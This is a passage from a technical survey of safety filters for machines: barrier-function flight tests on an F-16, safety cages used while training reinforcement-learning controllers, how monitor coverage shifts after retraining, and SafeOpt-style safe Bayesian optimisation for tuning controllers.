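| Filter | Work done in advance | Work at each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Find a valid h | Solve one small optimisation problem | A valid h is hard to find, and its safe set is usually smaller than the largest one |
| Predictive filter | Find a small terminal set | Plan many steps ahead | Heavy computing while the machine runs |
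| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Compute V over the whole grid | Look up V | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |

### Flight tests on an F-16

The most demanding published test of a barrier-function filter took place on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. An AI pilot can fly the aircraft, but in these tests the filter supervised a human who was told to try to break the limits.

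The filter's model of the aircraft has eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor. It treats the aircraft as a point mass, ignores wind and changes in airspeed, and sets the angle of attack to zero. It also assumes the roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag. A grid over eight variables would be too large to be practical, so the filter uses the backup set method. The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. A state counts as safe if the aircraft could complete this turn from that state without breaking a limit.

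At each moment the software simulates the turn and calculates

h_I = min{ h_b at the end of the turn, smallest h during the turn }

where h measures the distance from the limits and h_b shows whether the aircraft has reached the backup set. It then blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I))

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control, so in the model the aircraft can't leave the safe set. The constant β sets how close to the boundary control shifts from the pilot to the backup manoeuvre.

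Blending can change an action slightly more than necessary. For the car with a 20-metre margin and β = 0.05 per metre, λ = e^(−1) = 0.37. If the network outputs no braking, the blend brakes at 0.37 × 5 = 1.8 m/s². If the network outputs 3 m/s² of braking, which the barrier filter would have left unchanged, the blend raises it to 3.7 m/s². But blending needs no optimisation and no derivatives of h_I, which take a lot of computation for an aircraft.

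The altitude test set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and later through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell and normal control returned. Other tests added a geofence, a vertical boundary that the aircraft may not cross. The filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence, and kept it parallel while the pilot tried to roll towards the fence.

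For the load factor, Singletary and colleagues simply clamped the command between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load factor overshot these limits by fractions of a g when the pilot pulled hard, because the response of the real controls is more complicated than the lag used to model it. They say that either adding a margin to the clamp or modelling the controls better could remove the overshoot.

They count all 14 test points as successes. That is good evidence that the method runs on a real aircraft and can withstand a hostile pilot, but 14 tests are too few to show that failures are rare. A filter that failed in one test out of ten would still have a 23 percent chance of passing all 14. The floor was also imaginary, so a mistake would only have taken the aircraft a few hundred feet lower through empty air. The tests did reveal some weaknesses. The aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude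 limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter, and the filter began to act rather far above the floor. Some tests produced rapid losses of speed, which the model couldn't predict because it has no equation for airspeed.

The proof still holds if a network replaces the pilot, provided that small changes in the state don't cause large jumps in the network's commands. These flights didn't show how a learned controller would behave near the limits. It might push against them for hours, whereas the pilot did so for minutes at a time and could switch the filter off, as happened at the end of one test.

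### Errors in the model

Each of these proofs holds for the equations in the filter, but the real machine may behave differently. Suppose the car's filter assumes braking of 5 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 80 percent of the braking commanded. If the car starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the network commands coasting throughout, the filter starts braking as before, but the car hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

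*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes a detailed simulation of a truck following another vehicle. The truck's engine, gearbox and brakes responded to acceleration commands with a delay that the filter's simple model ignored. The truck avoided a crash, but h became negative. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports a similar gap between commanded and actual acceleration on a real automated truck.

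*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a small error causes only a small violation, because a slightly larger set stays invariant despite disturbances. This works because the inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh forces h to rise again when it is negative. If disturbances make h fall up to 1 m/s faster than the filter expects, and α is 0.5, then h never drops below −2 metres. A designer can allow for this by adding two metres to the gap the car must keep.

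This reply works for the car in the running example only if the designer keeps some braking in reserve by using a lower value of a in the formula. Otherwise, the filter already requires all the available braking at h = 0, so none is left to push h back up. With a = 4, the filter requires 3 m/s² at 60 metres instead of 2.5, so a car with ideal brakes slows slightly earlier than it has to. The tunable design for trucks adds most of its extra caution near the boundary, where errors matter, and much less in ordinary driving.

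### Delay

A delay between a command and its effect is a model error that engineers can often measure and correct. Suppose the brakes respond half a second late. At 60 metres, the filter calculates a margin of 20 metres and commands braking at 2.5 m/s². By the time the brakes respond, a coasting car has only 10 metres of margin left and must brake at 3.75 m/s².

Predictor feedback solves this by calculating where the car will be when the command takes effect, and applying the inequality to that state. The filter can do this because it has access to the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) reports truck simulations in which this worked better than ignoring the delay or treating it as a random disturbance. However, errors in the estimated delay make the prediction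 less accurate. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a safety term that grows near the boundary. Its guarantee requires a known limit on the effect of the prediction error.

### Conflicting limits

A filter may have to enforce several limits that no single action satisfies. If the barrier inequality requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and a comfort rule forbids braking harder than 2 m/s², the quadratic program has no solution. Kiss and colleagues note that this can happen even when each constraint is easy to satisfy by itself. Without a solution, the filter returns no action, so designers need to know about such conflicts before the machine runs.

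For some systems, designers can check in advance whether the limits conflict. Kiss and colleagues derive an exact condition for the case of one limit on the state and one on the input. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that certify a whole region of states at once, but only for linear systems. The check can also identify conflicts that no adjustment of the filter's settings would remove.

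Where a conflict remains possible, designers can turn some limits into soft constraints, which the machine may break but is penalised for breaking. The optimisation then always has a solution, and if the penalty is high enough, the machine breaks a limit only when it has to. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, use this idea to repair predictive filters, which can fail after even a minor model error. They add an optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the machine back to states where the original filter works. Softening the limits doesn't determine which one the machine should break. The car should obviously sacrifice comfort first, but if it must either hit the obstacle or be hit from behind by a lorry, someone has to decide beforehand how to weigh the two.

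### Filters that block the task

A safety filter can keep a robot from reaching its goal even when each correction is as small as possible. Suppose the robot's controller always heads straight for the goal and a wide pillar stands directly in the way. As the robot approaches, the permitted action closest to the controller's command is to move forward more and more slowly, until the robot stops in front of the pillar for good. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and two other side effects: paths that wander off without limit and loops that the machine repeats forever.

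Predictive filters and reachability calculations help because they take future states into account. But even these filters measure how far an action departs from the requested one, and going round the pillar is a large departure. Ames and colleagues include the goal in the optimisation as a soft constraint. Their cruise control slows below the desired speed when a slower car is ahead and returns to it when the road clears. This resolves a conflict between speed and distance, but it doesn't find a way round an obstacle. For that, the robot needs a planner that accounts for the pillar, or a controller that has learned to stop requesting the blocked path.

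## Training a controller inside a safety cage

A controller can learn to stop requesting blocked actions if it trains with the safety cage or filter running. Engineers use the cage in three ways during training. It can block dangerous actions, so that trial and error does no damage. It can trigger a penalty in the learner's reward each time it intervenes. It can also produce corrected examples for the learner to imitate, each pairing a situation with the cage's action. Many designs combine these uses.

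### Blocking an action before or after the choice

A shield is a safety cage that software computes from a written safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a learner that controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, and once the valve opens it has to stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore keeps the valve shut above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank. (The software treats the surroundings as an opponent and allows only actions after which the opponent can't force a violation.)

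A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of the actions that are safe at that moment, and the learner picks one. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Both enforce the same rule, but they give the learner different experience.

Suppose the car in the running example is 41 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. A preemptive shield allows only full braking, so the learner finds out what braking does but learns nothing about coasting. With a post-posed shield, the learner can request coasting, but the shield brakes instead. A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 19.5 m/s. The learner's conclusion depends on how the engineers record the event.

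| Action recorded | Reward recorded | What the record teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | As usual | Coasting here is safe, and even slows the car |
| Coast | Reduced by a penalty | Coasting here is a bad choice |
| Full braking | As usual | Full braking works here (nothing about coasting) |

Alshiekh and colleagues point out that with the first kind of record, unsafe requests can become part of the learner's best strategy, because the shield always turns them into safe actions. A penalty discourages such requests but doesn't guarantee that none remain. In both cases, the researchers keep the shield on after training.

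A preemptive shield avoids the false lesson about coasting, but it needs a learner that can choose from a changing list of safe actions. A post-posed shield works with any controller, even one that is already trained. In simulations, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues also simulated a car learning to drive round a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In an underwater video game, the shield prevented violations and left the score about the same. Penalties could do harm, though. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only learner to find the best route was one that received no penalties. (It also ranked three actions at each step, so that the shield could use the first safe one.)

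A shield is only as reliable as its model of the surroundings, which someone usually has to write by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates this model automatically for simulated grid worlds, where the program already contains the rules, unlike on a real road.

### The motorway experiments

In 2019, Kuutti and colleagues used corrected examples to retrain the deliberately weak network from their motorway tests. They added the cage's interventions to the original recordings, about one new example for every thousand old ones, and trained the network for another 100,000 steps. In a new ten-hour test with the cage still on, interventions fell from 360 to 198, and the shortest headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds.

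The method resembles DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that a learner's own driving leads to. Using a cage takes less work than having a human expert label the data, but the network learns less from it. The cage labels only the moments when the network brakes too little, and its label is the least braking that the rules accept, whereas a good driver would have slowed down earlier. The result also comes from a single retraining and about ten emergency stops per test. The retrained network drove only with the cage on, so the experiment can't show whether it would still have crashed without it.

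In their 2021 study, Kuutti and colleagues used the cage during reinforcement learning. The reward was highest at a headway of 2 seconds, and the learner lost 0.1 points for every time step in which it broke the cage's limits, a mild penalty given that a perfect step earned about 1 point. Over 5,000 training episodes, the deep network collided 30 times without the cage and never with it. Both versions reached about the same reward, but the one with the cage and the penalty did so sooner.

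The researchers then switched the cage off and gave each network 120 simulated drives of up to five minutes.

| Network | Training | Drives that ended in a crash | Shortest headway | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Alone | 0 | 1.53 s | 15.3 m |
| Deep | With the cage | 0 | 1.69 s | 13.4 m |
| Shallow | Alone | 120 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Shallow | With the cage | 0 | 0.79 s | 5.8 m |

The cage made training safer for the deep network but hardly changed how it drove afterwards. Its shortest headway was slightly longer and its shortest gap slightly shorter. The shallow network improved much more, but without the cage it had crashed in every drive. The cage let it learn in a training run that would otherwise have failed, presumably by keeping the car going for long enough. That is useful, but it is different from making a competent driver safer. Kuutti and colleagues deliberately chose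 poor settings for the shallow network, and they report one trained network of each kind.

The researchers also trained the car ahead to cause collisions. The shallow network trained with the safety cage still avoided collisions, though its headway shrank considerably when the car ahead could slow to 12 m/s instead of 17 m/s. The shallow network trained without the cage kept crashing.

### Reliance on the cage

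These uncaged drives are some evidence that a learner doesn't come to rely on its cage, but other experiments have found that it can. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested them with and without their cages. They found that agents "sometimes" become dependent. The result can vary from one random seed to the next, so a single trained network, like each of Kuutti's, isn't enough to answer the question.

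Their hardest tasks were simulated spacecraft dockings, in which the cage enforced a speed limit that decreased near the target. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a barrier-function filter. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

| Task | Training | Success with the cage or filter on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
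| Docking in two dimensions | Cage, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Cage and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Cage, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Cage and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Robot among obstacles | Filter, no penalty | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Robot among obstacles | Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Robot among obstacles | Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
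| Robot among obstacles | Neither | – | 51.4% |

(The docking figures are for one of four cage designs and one of two learning algorithms.)

The robot trained with a filter and no penalty did worse on its own than the robot that had never had a filter, as would be expected if it had learned the false lesson about coasting. Adding a penalty removed most of the robot's reliance on the filter, and the penalty alone seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. Penalty-only training reached 91.9 percent and the combination reached 92.7 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 trials. With random disturbances to the robot's motion, the combination had a clearer lead, 91.7 percent against 87.6. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty. It climbed steps 30 centimetres high with no filter running, which a robot trained with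 neither couldn't do.

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents that must work without a cage after training performed most consistently when they were trained without one and penalised for actual violations. This is acceptable in simulation, where a spacecraft crash does no real damage. Where training must avoid violations, they recommend a cage with a penalty. They also found that Simplex-style switches produced better agents than filters that make small corrections. They attribute this to the switch intervening only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more.

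The size of the penalty matters too. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, taught a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, and subtracted from each step's reward

c × (requested action − filtered action)²

where c is a weight. If a filter changed the car's request from coasting to braking at 2.5 m/s², a weight of 0.1 would give a penalty of 0.1 × 2.5² = 0.6 points. With c = 1, the drone scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. With c = 10, it scored 211 either way. Yet even that drone broke its limits when it flew without the filter, so an undiminished score didn't mean that it had become safe. A drone that trained without a filter had the opposite problem. It scored 222 alone and 200 once the filter was on, since it had never learned to work with the corrections.

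Filtering reduced the share of training steps that broke a limit from 83 percent to 0.2 percent. On a real drone, filtered training scored up to 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for plain training. Plain training with a penalty for violations scored 312, so most of the gain didn't require a filter.

Comparisons like these need care, because when Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published studies of safe learning and gave the protected and unprotected learners equal conditions, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. A common fault was letting only the protected learner start from easy states. The main drone comparison partly shares this fault, because only the filtered drone was certain to begin each training episode in a state it could recover from. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested that advantage on its own and found that it sped up learning considerably.

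### Keeping the filter on

A learner's reliance on the safety filter does no harm if the filter is never removed. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that keeping the filter on need not reduce final performance. They treat the filter as part of the learner's environment. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the learner can still carry out any safe strategy, and the filter turns every other strategy into a safe one. The learner's best achievable performance therefore equals that of the best safe controller.

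The proof assumes a learner that eventually finds its best strategy and a perfect filter, so it does not hold if the filter is overcautious. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² but its filter assumes only 4 m/s², the learner can never try braking as late as the car safely could. In Oh and colleagues' simulations of a small wheeled vehicle, a filter that checked whether the vehicle could still stop allowed no violations in any of five training runs on each of two tasks. The vehicle trained with this filter did at least as well as those trained without one. A neural approximation of the perfect filter allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter.

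Later research has mostly kept the filter in place. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to get past each other to a touchdown line. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In simulation, robots that trained and played with the same filter beat robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods. The paper's proof requires perfect filters and two players who both keep to safe moves, but the filter they used was learned. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its controller through a filter, with no safety term in the reward, and such training does not teach the controller to be safe without the filter.

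*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested removing a cage and its penalty from the training of controllers that choose how long to wait between commands. On a simulated quadrotor, the average wait fell from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds and control became much less precise. Because the cage and the penalty were removed together, the test can't show which of them had helped.

### Errors that the cage misses

A safety cage usually intervenes less as the controller inside it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter around a simulated drifting car made heavy corrections early in training and few later on. But this decline is reassuring only if the cage detects every dangerous action.

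Suppose a controller makes 100 errors that would each cause a crash, and the cage catches 80 of them. Training on the interventions eliminates 75 of those 80 errors and none of the other 20. There are still 20 crashes, although the drop in interventions from 80 to 5 looks like excellent progress. The cage's coverage, the share of would-be crashes that it prevents, has fallen from 80 percent to 5 out of 25, or 20 percent.

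Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated town to look for changes in coverage. A single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, drove the car. A separate monitor with no machine learning detected obstacles with lidar and braked. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and drove each version through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

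Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same drives with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. The table shows the results for normal traffic and for traffic with twice as many vehicles.

| Version | Normal: crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Busy: crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
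|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

At every level of traffic, version 5 was the safest driver without the monitor, but version 2 was safer than version 5 with it. The difference was tiny in normal traffic. With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26 percent less often than version 2 without the monitor and 18 percent more often with it. Averaged over the four levels, the monitored car crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with version 2 and 0.174 times with version 5. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured on version 2 also held for version 5 would have predicted 0.107 for version 5, which is 39 percent too low.

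The number of crashes that the cage misses increased here, whereas it stays constant in the example of the 100 errors. Unless the increase was due to chance, the later training must have added errors that the monitor misses while removing other errors.

Even version 5 of the driver was very poor, crashing about every 3.4 kilometres on its own in normal traffic. Terrosi and colleagues offer their numbers as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. They did not use the monitor in training, and they leave open whether training on its alerts would make the loss of coverage worse.

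Kuutti's experiments can't show whether a controller's remaining errors collect in the cage's blind spots, because the cage had none in these tests. The only hazard on the simulated motorway was the car ahead, and the cage always had the distance to it. The fall from 360 to 198 interventions was therefore probably a real improvement, especially as the shortest headway also grew. On a real road, with hazards that the cage doesn't cover, the same fall could be much weaker evidence of improvement. Crash counts from the drives without the cage are better evidence, but those drives took place on the same one-lane motorway.

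The proof for the stopping-distance rule still holds after retraining, but a measured coverage figure may not, because it describes only the controller that drove in the tests. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the network, which is far more work than testing each separately.

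## Safe Bayesian optimisation and how it enlarges a safe region

Reinforcement learning can take millions of trials, and a safety cage has to intervene when one becomes dangerous. When a controller has only a few adjustable settings, engineers can instead choose only trials that are very likely to be safe. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses the result of each trial to work out which other settings are safe enough to try.

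### Searching without a bad trial

Let f(x) be the performance of a controller with setting x. Nobody has a formula for f. Engineers can only run the machine with a chosen setting and record a noisy result,

y = f(x) + noise

Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for the setting x with the highest value of an unknown function f, but every setting it tests must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. In many problems the safety measure is a separate unknown function, g.

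In the running example, the setting is the gap b at which the car starts to brake at a steady 4 m/s². The car should stop close to the obstacle without touching it, so g is the distance left when it stops. The engineers know from experience that b = 60 metres is safe, but they don't know that the limit is 50 metres.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting in as few trials as possible. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, explain that tens of experiments may be enough because engineers have already designed the controller's structure and only a few settings need tuning. That structure also limits how good the result can be.

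Ordinary Bayesian optimisation is risky on a real machine because the most informative trial is often far from anything already tested. Several variants deal with failures, and Stenger and colleagues complain that earlier reviews often confuse these variants.

| Kind of search | Violations during the search |
|---|---|
| Constrained | Allowed, as long as the final setting meets the limit |
| With a failure budget | Allowed up to a fixed number |
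| Crash-tolerant | Allowed, though a failed run may yield no measurement except that it failed |
| Cautious | Less likely, for example because the search takes small steps, but with no guarantee |
| Safe | None, with high probability |

A constrained search would suit the car in a simulator, where hitting the obstacle does no damage and shows where the limit is. On a test track, the engineers would want a safe search.

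### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

To judge a setting that nobody has tried, the search needs a prediction and a measure of how wrong it could be. A Gaussian process provides both. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and a function called the kernel specifies how similar. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the typical size of the function's values, and the length-scale ℓ determines how far apart two settings can be before their results are only weakly correlated.

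Before any trial, the model predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of s. Suppose a trial at x₁ then gives the result y, with measurement noise of standard deviation σₙ. The new prediction μ and its standard deviation σ at any setting x are

μ(x) = k(x, x₁) y / (s² + σₙ²)

σ²(x) = s² − k(x, x₁)² / (s² + σₙ²)

With several trials, the formulas keep the same form but use a list of results **y**, a list **k**(x) of kernel values between x and each tested setting, and a matrix K of kernel values between the tested settings:

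μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = s² − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

The confidence bounds are the prediction plus and minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The table shows them for a multiplier of 2 after one trial at x = 0 that gave y = 1, with s = 1, ℓ = 1 and σₙ = 0.1.

| Setting x | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
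| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.99 | −1.85 | 2.12 |

If the safety threshold is 0, the setting 0.4 is very likely to be safe, since its lower bound is positive. The setting 0.5 has almost the same prediction but isn't yet safe enough to try. At x = 2, the model's prediction is almost as uncertain as it was before any data.

Before the first trial, the lower bound was −2 at every setting, so the model alone was not enough to show that any setting was safe. The search therefore needs a starting point already known to be safe from another source. The length-scale is just as important, because with ℓ = 2 instead of 1, the same single result would certify settings up to about 0.92 instead of about 0.46, without any new information about the machine.

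### SafeOpt, line by line

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard algorithm, SafeOpt. Its inputs are a finite list of candidate settings, a Gaussian process model, the threshold h, a seed set S₀ of settings known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast f can change, so two settings a distance d apart can't differ in performance by more than L × d. For the car, L = 1, because starting to brake one metre later leaves one metre less at the end.

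Each round t has six steps.

1. **Update the bounds.** For every setting, compute μ(x) ± √β_t σ(x) from the trials so far, where √β_t is the multiplier. Keep only the part of this interval that overlaps with the previous round's. Call its ends l_t(x) and u_t(x). Because of the overlap rule, the bounds can tighten but never loosen.

2. **Find the safe set.** A setting x′ is safe if some setting x that was already safe has a lower bound high enough to cover the distance between them:

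   S_t = { x′ : l_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1} }

3. **Find the possible expanders.** These are safe settings where a good result could make at least one new setting safe. The test is the same, but it uses the upper bound, the most optimistic value:

   G_t = { x in S_t : u_t(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside S_t }

4. **Find the possible maximisers.** These are safe settings that could still turn out to be the best. A setting drops out if its upper bound is below another safe setting's lower bound:

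   M_t = { x in S_t : u_t(x) ≥ the largest l_t in S_t }

5. **Choose the next trial.** Among the expanders and maximisers, take the setting with the widest interval, u_t(x) − l_t(x).

6. **Run the trial** and add the result to the data.

Step 5 ignores how good a setting seems because favouring promising settings can stop the safe set from growing. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the safe setting with the highest upper bound. Settings at the edge of the safe set often perform poorly, so this rule sometimes never tests them and misses better settings beyond them.

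### Two steps and a gap

Suppose x can be 0 or more, the safety threshold is 0 and the Lipschitz constant L is 1. A trial at x = 0 gives a lower bound of 0.5 and an upper bound of 0.7. If we use only the Lipschitz constant to extend these bounds to other settings, a setting x′ is safe when 0.5 − x′ ≥ 0, so the safe set now runs from 0 to 0.5.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
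| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

All three points are possible expanders, and all three are possible maximisers because their upper bounds are above 0.5, the best lower bound. SafeOpt tries x = 0.5 next because it has the widest interval. If that trial also gives a lower bound of 0.5, SafeOpt certifies every point within 0.5 of x = 0.5 as safe, and the safe set grows to x = 1.0.

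Now suppose that performance dips below the threshold between x = 1.2 and x = 1.6, then recovers. The best setting is x = 3, where f = 1.3, while f never exceeds 0.7 before the dip. SafeOpt will never reach x = 3. Since f is 0 at x = 1.2 and changes by at most 1 per unit, a setting x before the dip has a performance of at most 1.2 − x. Even a perfect measurement there can certify settings only up to x + (1.2 − x) = 1.2. If the trials can determine f only to within 0.1, the safe set stops at 1.1 or earlier.

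Sui and colleagues therefore don't promise the best setting overall. They define the settings that a search could certify from a set S if it learned f to within an error ε:

R_ε(S) = S together with { x : f(x′) − ε − L d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S }

Applying this operation to the seed set again and again, until nothing new appears, gives the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀). The highest performance in that set is the reachable optimum, f*_ε. An engineer who knows of a safe setting on the far side of the dip can add it to the seed set, and the search will then expand from both. (GoSafe, the method that Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) develop further, can sometimes find such a region by itself.)

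The car's safety measure has no dip, so the search can get close to the limit. A trial at b = 60 leaves 10 metres. If the measurement is accurate to within 1 metre, the lower bound is 9 metres, which certifies every setting down to b = 51. A trial at b = 51 leaves 1 metre, with the same possible error, so the lower bound is 0 and the search stops. Repeating that trial to reduce the error to 0.2 metres would certify settings down to b = 50.2.

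### The safety and convergence theorem

The theorem for SafeOpt makes four assumptions:

- f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L.
- The squared RKHS norm of f is at most B. This norm measures how complex a function is relative to the chosen kernel, so a wiggly function has a larger one.
- The noise averages zero, whatever has happened before, and never exceeds a fixed bound σ.
- The seed set contains at least one setting, and every setting in it is safe.

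The width of the confidence bounds must follow

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γ_t is the most information that t trials could provide about f. Let t* be the smallest positive whole number for which

t* / (β_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²)

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings in the reachable set when there is no measurement error. Then for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, both of these statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

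- f(x_t) ≥ h for every trial t ≥ 1.
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*, where x̂_t is the safe setting with the highest lower bound.

In words, every trial is safe, and after enough trials the recommended setting is within ε of the reachable optimum.

The probability covers the whole search, so with δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of searches would contain no unsafe trial. This is much stronger than a 95 percent chance that each trial is safe, under which a search of 30 independent trials would have a 79 percent chance of including at least one unsafe trial.

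The proof relies on the list of settings being finite. While the safe set stays the same, each trial reduces the uncertainty about the remaining expanders and maximisers. Once the uncertainty about every expander is below ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or the search has already certified everything in R̄_ε(S₀). The safe set can grow only a limited number of times, so the search ends. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side of the condition for t*, so the search needs at least four times as many trials.

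The formula for β_t also gives extremely wide bounds. With B = 1, γ_t = 2 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier √β_t at the tenth trial is about 300. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 would take about 90,000 repeats of one trial, even if the multiplier stopped growing. The StageOpt paper, described below, uses a later result that gives a multiplier of about 4.5 for the same numbers. That bound is much closer to practical use, but it still requires knowing B.

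Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions that fitted its assumptions, with 100 starting points for each. It was very unlikely to test a setting below the threshold, and on average it found better settings than the simpler rule. They also tested it on two sets of recorded data. In one, it recommended films to a user while trying to avoid any the user would rate below the average of all ratings. In the other, it chose electrode patterns for rats with spinal cord injuries, based on 351 recorded stimulations. An ordinary search soon broke the limit in both tests. SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations in the film test, but very rarely.

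### Tuning a quadrotor

The first use on a real robot came soon afterwards. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. The controller commands a tilt

u = k₁ (position − target) + k₂ (velocity)

and the search had to find good values for the two gains, k₁ and k₂. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the researchers scored the first five seconds, with penalties for being away from the target, for moving or tilting too much and for large commands.

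They made one important change to SafeOpt. Since the Lipschitz constant is hard to know in practice, they removed it and used the Gaussian process alone. A setting is safe if its own lower bound is above the threshold:

S_n = { a : l_n(a) ≥ J_min }

To test whether a setting is a possible expander, the software updates the model as if a trial there had produced the setting's upper bound, then checks whether any new setting would count as safe.

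The candidates were 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that would certainly crash the drone. The search started from k₁ = k₂ = −0.4, which was stable but slow to settle. The threshold had to be slightly worse than the starting performance, because if they had been equal, the uncertainty would have pushed every neighbouring setting below the threshold and the search could not have left its starting point. The researchers used a multiplier of 2 and a length-scale of 0.05 for both gains, which assumes that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 can make a large difference.

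The search ran for 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of scored flight. The first few trials stayed close to the starting gains until the model had established a small safe region. Later trials spread out to enlarge it, then clustered around the best gains. No trial fell below the threshold, and the final controller reached the target quickly and smoothly.

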